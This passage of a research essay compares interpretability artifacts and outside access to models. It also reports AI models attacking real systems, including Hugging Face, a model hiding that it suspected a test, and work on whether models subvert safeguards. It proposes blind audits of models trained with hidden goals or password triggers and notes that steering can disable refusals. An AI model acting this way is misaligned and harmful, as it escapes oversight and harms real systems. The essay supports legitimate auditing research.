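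The last two results are more impressive than the 95%. Random text is an easy comparison because a passage about tax law won't activate a neuron for tornadoes, so even a description that is much too broad could score very well. OpenAI's scores had the same weakness, which is why EleutherAI's Delphi now looks for near misses. The simulation test checks whether the description captures what the neuron does for the model, and the writing test shows that an agent can use the description to produce the neuron's strongest response. Neither test reveals much about weak activations, which Goodfire mostly sets aside.

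When Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Whether those activations can safely be ignored depends on how serious that rise is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that similar figures for autoencoders looked better than they were, because when a model is already good, even a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of a great deal of training. The same caution applies to Goodfire's figure.

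The model may also have been a favourable choice. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and all of those in a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. Models without experts needed more, 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 and 37.9% for the smallest.

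In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. This may not explain Goodfire's result, because the Qwen model's router depends less on which token it is handling, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the explanation on that model.

Cammarata illustrates how much results have changed since 2023, when about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in the OpenAI project. In the new audits of Qwen3-32B, 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. These audits are preliminary, and the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which readers might count as one theme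 or three.

Anthropic Fellows Shone and Dunlap avoided some of this by judging a neuron on what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron represented two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of small changes in activations over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some noisy positions corrupt this average, and they have since made a version of the lens that mostly discards those positions. The 1% figure therefore depends on a method that is still being improved, though nothing suggests that a better lens would overturn it. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts tend to be spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

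In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on practical tasks. They had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons by their descriptions, the text that activated them and what they added to the output. The chosen neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The AxBench result for detection was similar. A researcher with examples of what she wants to detect is probably better off training a classifier, but a published description can be a good start if she has none.

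Arora and colleagues have also built a pipeline that traces circuits directly through neurons. If such tools keep improving, the most useful thing to publish may be a good set of neuron descriptions, like Goodfire's atlas, rather than another dictionary.

### The test text can decide the result

The results of all these tests depend on which text the researchers used. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but asked what was in its dataset. People want interpretability mainly to anticipate strange behaviour in new situations, where an explanation that works on familiar text may not help. An explanation should at least help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

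testingthewaters suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and odd tokens that are known to confuse models. Another suggestion is a random pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from an invented environment, followed by a request to predict the next one. Nothing like it would be in the training data, so a neuron's usual topic might say very little about its role.

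This objection applies at least as much to autoencoders, since their makers choose text both for training the dictionary and for writing the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen point to earlier work in which the same neuron seemed to mean different things in different datasets. Goodfire trained its Llama autoencoders on chats, so the labels might well be less accurate on source code or scientific papers. Publishers could easily test their labels on several kinds of text and report a separate score for each.

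The objection means that 95% accuracy on ordinary passages is weak evidence about jailbreaks, which matter much more for safety, though it doesn't show that the neuron results are wrong.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic did as much as any laboratory to popularise autoencoders, and its interpretability team long hoped to break models down into parts that people could understand completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now puts more effort into work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models for bad intentions they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

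Some of the reasons for wanting tools that read a model's activations are unrelated to whether dictionaries are accurate. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore stop being a good way to catch problems, which makes these tools more urgent. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and needed to know what the models were thinking at the time.

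A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but researchers have had more success turning activations into text. Anthropic's production monitors draw on such methods, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

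Two of the laboratories that invested most in dictionaries have thus moved towards tools for specific problems. This shift does not prove that dictionaries don't work, and Goodfire's optimism about neurons suggests the opposite. Still, these teams had access to better models and more computing power than anyone outside, and would have had strong reason to continue if complete dictionaries had been producing useful results.

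### A blind test on models with hidden behaviours

The best way to test whether these artifacts are accurate enough would be to train hidden behaviours into models and have auditors use each kind of artifact to look for them, without being told what they are. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good choice because Goodfire's autoencoder, Neuronpedia's labels and Anthropic's natural language autoencoder are already available for it. One team would train many copies, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as pursuing a secret goal or acting differently when given a password. It would also include copies with no hidden behaviour, to check whether auditors using an artifact report one anyway.

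Other people, or AI agents, would then audit the copies. Some would get a dictionary with labels, some neuron descriptions, some the text descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, and some only nnsight, to record and change activations. A last group would only chat with the model, because AxBench showed how strong a simple baseline can be. All auditors would have the same time and computing budget, and the judges wouldn't know which tools each auditor had used.

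*AuditBench* already measures how well AI agents find hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap report that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original helps an auditor. In Anthropic's hidden-motive test, natural language autoencoders helped agents more than other tools did. But Anthropic made both the tool and the misaligned model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

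It would have to be fairly large. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of audits needed for each set of tools is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Telling 15% from 3%, roughly the gap in Anthropic's test, takes about 85 audits per tool, and telling 50% from 40% takes about 385. They should cover many different secrets, because 85 audits of one model might only show which tool suits that secret. With human experts this would be very expensive, but AI agents could do most of it.

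Fine-tuning can create directions that weren't in the original model, and a dictionary trained on the original would miss them. The organisers could also train a new dictionary on each altered copy, to see whether the published one failed because it was out of date or because dictionaries are a poor tool for the job. If the new dictionaries worked and the published one didn't, outsiders would need to be able to train their own for every model they wanted to audit.

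## Which models outsiders can study, at what cost and for how long

Even an accurate dictionary of a model's features is of little use to someone who can't run the model. The tools from OpenAI, Goodfire, NDIF and EleutherAI differ greatly in which models they cover, what hardware a user needs and how long they keep working. To compare them, suppose a researcher wants to find a feature in a large open-weight model, measure it on a million tokens of her own text, then change it and see what the model writes.

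She chooses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B because Goodfire has published a dictionary for its layer 50. She searches the labels on Neuronpedia and finds latent 65,279, "running large models". According to Neuronpedia, it makes the tokens "models", "model" and the Chinese word for "model" more likely. She can't tell whether the latent responds specifically to language models or just as strongly to climate models, so she wants to try it on her own text.

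### How much hardware and how much data

Each of Llama's 70 billion parameters takes up two bytes, so the weights alone need:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes at least two H100s, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and four would be more comfortable. A researcher doesn't need them for long. The model uses about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for a million tokens, which would take one H100 about six minutes at 40% of its peak speed. If each GPU rents for $5 an hour, four of them cost $100 for five hours. Most funded projects can afford that, though a student who expects to repeat the experiment fifty times probably can't.

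The activations take up far more space than the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the width of the 70-billion-parameter model's residual stream as 8,192 numbers, so for one layer:

8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 KB per token

16 KB × 1 million tokens ≈ 16 GB

A token of English averages just under four characters, so a million tokens of text take up about 4 MB. If the model is on someone else's server, a researcher can upload that text in about a second, but downloading the activations at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 minutes.

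Goodfire's dictionary is small by comparison, a single 4.3 GB file. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the dictionary to analyse collections of text, confirms the width that the file size implies, 65,536 latents. It found existing descriptions for 61,521 of them, which leaves about 4,000 without one. Goodfire's filter removed about 2,300, so it can explain only some of the missing descriptions.

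### Run the autoencoder where the model is

If the server that runs Llama also runs the autoencoder, the researcher has much less to download. Goodfire's dictionary has 65,536 latents, of which an average of 121 are active on each token. With that many latents, the server can send each active latent's index in two bytes, and it can send the activation in another two.

| What the server sends back | Per token | For a million tokens |
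|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 16,384 bytes | 16.4 GB |
| Every active latent | 484 bytes | 0.48 GB |
| One chosen latent | 2 bytes | 2 MB |

To measure only latent 65,279, the server doesn't even need the whole dictionary. It needs the latent's row of encoder weights, w, and its bias, b. To change the latent, it also needs the latent's dictionary direction, d:

a = max(0, w · x + b)

x_new = x + (a_new − a) · d

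Here x is the activation at layer 50, a is the latent's current strength and a_new is the strength the researcher wants. The second formula gives the same result as Goodfire's method of adding back the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. The vectors w and d have 8,192 numbers each and together take up about 64 KB. The researcher can upload 4 MB of text and 64 KB of weights, and get back 2 MB of results instead of 16 GB.

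This shortcut works because Goodfire's autoencoder calculates each latent separately. With a TopK autoencoder, the server would have to calculate every latent to tell whether the chosen one was among the k largest.

### Where the task stops in each channel

OpenAI published the first of these dictionaries, but its releases don't help with this task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) places its large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the only working autoencoders the company has released are for GPT-2 small. The researcher could do the whole task with those on a laptop, but GPT-2 small is too weak for many of the questions she might have. For GPT-4, she could only browse the viewer. Neuronpedia lists dictionaries for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but an independent researcher, Andy Arditi, trained them.

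With enough GPUs, an outside researcher can use Goodfire's files to do everything except follow a feature into other layers, because the dictionary covers only one. She has to get the feature labels from Neuronpedia. Goodfire's own API has closed, so a researcher without GPUs would need an alternative such as Neuronpedia's API. It accepts up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request, so a million tokens would take at least 977 requests. A short script could send them if usage limits allowed it.

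An outside researcher might not need to send any prompts herself. Neuronpedia built its page for each latent by running 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, from the same chat dataset that Goodfire trained on. It also offers its labels and page data for download. That data would be enough to see what latent 65,279 responds to in ordinary chats, but not how it responds to other text, such as climate science papers.

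NDIF lets a researcher measure and change activations without owning a GPU, but she has to supply the feature herself. Goodfire trained its dictionary on Llama 3.3, while the 70-billion-parameter model that NDIF keeps loaded is Llama 3.1. Both have activations of 8,192 numbers, so her code would run on the wrong model without an error, and the results might look sensible. She would have to request Llama 3.3 through the on-demand loading that NDIF advertises. If she is outside the United States, she would need a collaborator there or another server.

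EleutherAI has no dictionary for a model this large. Its biggest ones are for 8-billion-parameter Llamas, which fit on one good GPU, so she could do the task on one of those models or use EleutherAI's sparsify library to train her own dictionary for the 70B model. On 8.5 billion tokens, the amount EleutherAI used for its second Llama 3 set, running the 70B model would take roughly 830 GPU-hours, or about 530 if she stopped each run at layer 50. Either would come to a few thousand dollars at the same rental price. She would then have to label the dictionary's features with Delphi.

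### What open training data adds

None of this would explain why Llama has the feature, because Meta hasn't published the training data. EleutherAI's argument that researchers need the data has had some unexpected support. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described how Goodfire had used Ai2's Olmo 3 models to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

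This training made Olmo more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one didn't. It then tested whether changing those pairs reduced the problem without losing the capability gains. Goodfire also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change that researchers would be unlikely to test for.

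Ai2 has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it's hard to see how Goodfire could have done the same with Llama. Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the checkpoints and the training recipe, all of which Ai2 publishes. The example also weakens the common complaint that full openness comes only with small, old models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, but Neuronpedia lists a dictionary for an Olmo 3 model with 32 billion, though that is still less than half the size of Llama 70B.

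### The four channels side by side

| | OpenAI | Goodfire | NDIF | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models described | GPT-2; GPT-4 in a viewer only | Llama 8B and 70B, DeepSeek R1 | Hosted open-weight models, up to DeepSeek R1 | Pythia up to 12B; Llama 8B |
| What users can change | Any activation in GPT-2, nothing in GPT-4 | Latents at the published layers | Any activation in a hosted model | Activations, weights and, for Pythia, the training data |
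| Training data | Not public | Public for the Llama dictionaries, not for Llama | Depends on the model | Public for Pythia, not for Llama |
| Licence | MIT for the neuron-explanation code | Meta's, for the Llama dictionaries | Open-source software; each model keeps its own licence | Apache 2.0 for Pythia |
| Cost to the user | A laptop is enough for GPT-2 small | Several large GPUs for the 70B model | Free, with queues and limits on who may use it | From a laptop to one good GPU |
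| Who maintains it | OpenAI | Goodfire for the files, Neuronpedia for the labels | Northeastern University, with federal money until 2028 | A small staff, with outside contributors |

For a single experiment on Llama 70B, the best choice is probably to combine a Goodfire dictionary and Neuronpedia's labels with either NDIF or rented GPUs. These channels complement each other more than their founders' arguments suggest. Starting with a published feature saves weeks for someone who can run the model, which is necessary because the feature is only a hypothesis until it is tested that way.

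However, all four columns have the same gap: the public cannot record or change activations in the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even where these companies describe a dictionary in detail, outsiders often can't repeat the training. *Llama Scope* compared its autoencoders with those for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and only its own had a public training dataset.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

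Outsiders can study a closed model by working inside the company that made it. In September 2026, after an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models isn't enough. It pointed out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. A model may also do harm inside the company before release, or notice that it is being tested.

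Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to its checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses for problems such as deception.

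Goodfire's task is the closest to the subject of published artifacts because, of the four, only Goodfire has the stated job of analysing the models' internals. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI was interested in buying Goodfire, which declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI.

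### What the assessors may publish

Apollo's terms with OpenAI give it more freedom to publish than evaluators had in some earlier evaluations. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how any removals affect what readers can judge.

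Interviews are harder to use. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but it can also delay embarrassing news.

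Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge whether it found no problems because there were none or because its access was restricted.

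### Is the access deep enough?

Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

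OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

The critics are right about the promise itself, since Transluce, which has signed up, states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Whether the access is enough depends on what the assessors are trying to find out. Apollo mainly needs the model, its written reasoning and the monitors to test whether a model's reasoning would reveal sabotage. Assessors trying to establish that no model has attempted sabotage during internal use would benefit greatly from knowing what engineers have noticed and complained about to each other, much of which is presumably on Slack.

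Even with full access, an embedded assessment can't replace a published artifact, because the public gets only a report by a few approved people. Another team can't rerun the experiment or look for something the first team missed. But the assessments are still worth having because they cover models that none of the four channels can reach.

### Structured access through a research API

Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights but gives approved researchers an API that allows more than an ordinary customer can do. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed this compromise in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They classified the kinds of access that safety research might need, counted how often published studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers. They found that too little access often limits research, but that the access needed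 varies greatly by field. Someone studying a model's answers may need only an unfiltered version of the model, while interpretability researchers need its internals. They recommended that developers build "research APIs" that give each project only the access it needs.

The task with latent 65,279 shows how small that minimum can be. The researcher needs to send two vectors and some text, and get back one number per token and the model's altered replies. NDIF has already built most of the infrastructure for this. Finding the feature would be harder, because the company would also have to provide a dictionary or let researchers train probes on its servers.

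Companies have good reason to worry about theft. Suppose a research API allowed unlimited downloads of activations from a model with the dimensions of Llama 70B. The last step of each MLP multiplies 28,672 neuron activations by a fixed matrix W to get 8,192 outputs:

Y = W X

Each column of X holds the neuron activations on one token, and each column of Y the matching outputs. With 28,672 sufficiently varied tokens, X becomes a square matrix, and an attacker could solve for the weights:

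W = Y X⁻¹

The two matrices take up about 2.1 GB at two bytes per number. Rounding would make the recovered weights inexact, but using more tokens would improve them. So anyone who can freely download the activations on both sides of such a step can in effect obtain its weights.

The objection is much weaker against an API that returns only small summaries. A researcher who measures one direction on a million tokens gets 2 MB of data, and would have to measure thousands of independent directions to rebuild the full activations. The company could allow a hundred directions per project and review requests for more. It would also have to monitor steered replies, because a user who can change activations may be able to switch off the model's refusals. It would probably have to restrict the code that researchers can run, as the first version of nnsight did, though later versions don't.

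*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both AI companies and outside evaluators need privacy, and considers using cryptography and special hardware to provide it. If a company can see exactly which hidden behaviours an evaluator is testing for, it can train the model to pass. Strong cryptography would be very slow for a large model today, so giving vetted researchers a limited API is more realistic. Security concerns justify the limits, but they aren't a convincing reason to deny researchers an API altogether.

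### Neuronpedia as the shared host

Much of what outsiders can do with older artifacts now depends on Neuronpedia. It lists OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 small and its weight-sparse models, Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 70B, and a set from EleutherAI for Llama 3.1 8B. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. It has offered an interpretability API since March 2024, which is longer than Goodfire's API lasted.

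Neuronpedia's record is good but not perfect. In January 2026 it still told visitors to its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page that they couldn't run their own text through the dictionary, although it had announced in November that they could. Such lapses are normal for a small team, but a researcher who read only that page would have given up for no reason. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page also lists only Goodfire's release, so if Neuronpedia stopped running that model, people without GPUs would have no obvious replacement.

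Neuronpedia runs on donations and lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Having several funders makes a sudden closure less likely. But Open Philanthropy also paid for EleutherAI's work on skip transcoders, so a change in Open Philanthropy's strategy could affect both an artifact's maker and its host. Anthropic helps fund a site that displays Anthropic's releases and invites outsiders to improve on them. Nothing suggests that this has influenced what Neuronpedia publishes, but a host with its own endowment would be safer.

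The platform is open source and its data can be downloaded, which is the best protection against losing it. A university could keep a copy of the labels cheaply, since five terabytes fit on one hard disk. Keeping a 70-billion-parameter model ready to answer requests is expensive, and an archive can't do that by storing files.

The weights also have a single point of failure, because Goodfire, EleutherAI and Anthropic all distribute dictionaries or verbalizers through Hugging Face. Storing a second copy of Goodfire's 4.3 GB file elsewhere would cost almost nothing.

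### After a newer model comes out

A dictionary describes one version of one model, so when the developer releases a better model, someone has to train a new dictionary. Often that is not the original publisher. Google DeepMind's latest suite covers Gemma 3, but Neuronpedia already lists autoencoders that David Chanin trained for Gemma 4. Chanin has also supplied dictionaries for Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. His work is encouraging, but it would be unwise to rely on one person for whole families of models.

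Old artifacts can still be useful. In November 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* developed its method on the 70-million-parameter Pythia from 2023 before trying it on larger models. It trained new autoencoders for Pythia, so the model had stayed useful longer than any particular set of autoencoders trained on it. A small model with known behaviour and many earlier results makes it easier to develop a new technique.

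Some uses hardly depend on whether the model is current. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs collections of text through Llama 70B and uses Goodfire's latents to compare, group and search them. The method uses Llama only to process text, so it remains valid when a better chatbot appears. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* still used Goodfire's smaller dictionary in June 2026, 17 months after its release. To guard against poor latents, it kept only those whose activation rose steadily over seven levels of increasingly sycophantic text.

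People can also update a dictionary themselves. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) used Neuronpedia's labels for a Llama Scope dictionary from 2024 to choose training examples for other models. It also adapted the dictionary to safety-related text. The share of variance the dictionary explained rose from 73% to 85% on one set of text, presumably the safety text, and stayed at about 76% on another. But 11,776 of the adapted dictionary's safety features had numbers that did not belong to safety features in the original. Researchers who adapt a dictionary therefore probably have to relabel its features to avoid being misled by the old labels.

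None of these examples helps an auditor who is worried about a model released last month. A three-year-old artifact is useful to her mainly because its method has been tested. To make a new one, she needs the code, the training data and enough computing power. Publishers that release their whole method therefore help her more than those that release only weights.

### Counting reuse over several years

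The disagreement over what outsiders need most would be easier to settle with a record of what they use. Download counts are a poor guide, because automated scripts can download a small model thousands of times and a single download of a dictionary can support a whole research project. In September 2026, Goodfire's page on Hugging Face showed what appear to be 55 recent downloads for the 70B dictionary and 64 for the 8B one, while the 160-million-parameter Pythia had millions.

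A better study would count, each year until about 2030, the papers that ran each artifact released since 2023. It should exclude papers that only cite an artifact, and record how old the artifact was when each paper used it and whether the result depended on somebody's server. NDIF would need to separate remote experiments from those run with nnsight on users' own machines, which its current totals don't do. It could also publish usage by model size.

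Once a year, someone independent should also try to run the example that comes with each release and record what breaks. AI agents could do most of this cheaply. A dictionary that loads but has lost its labels, or a script that works only with an old version of the library, would count as partly broken.

If researchers moved to larger models soon after NDIF started hosting them, that would be good evidence that lack of access had been holding them back. If they mostly stayed with GPT-2 and 8-billion-parameter models, as users of eDIF (the European trial of NDIF's software) did in 2025, finished dictionaries for small models would look like better value. A steady rise in studies that trace behaviours to training data, as Goodfire did with Olmo, would support EleutherAI's view. NDIF's federal grant ends in April 2028, so usage figures for large models would be most useful if published before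 then.
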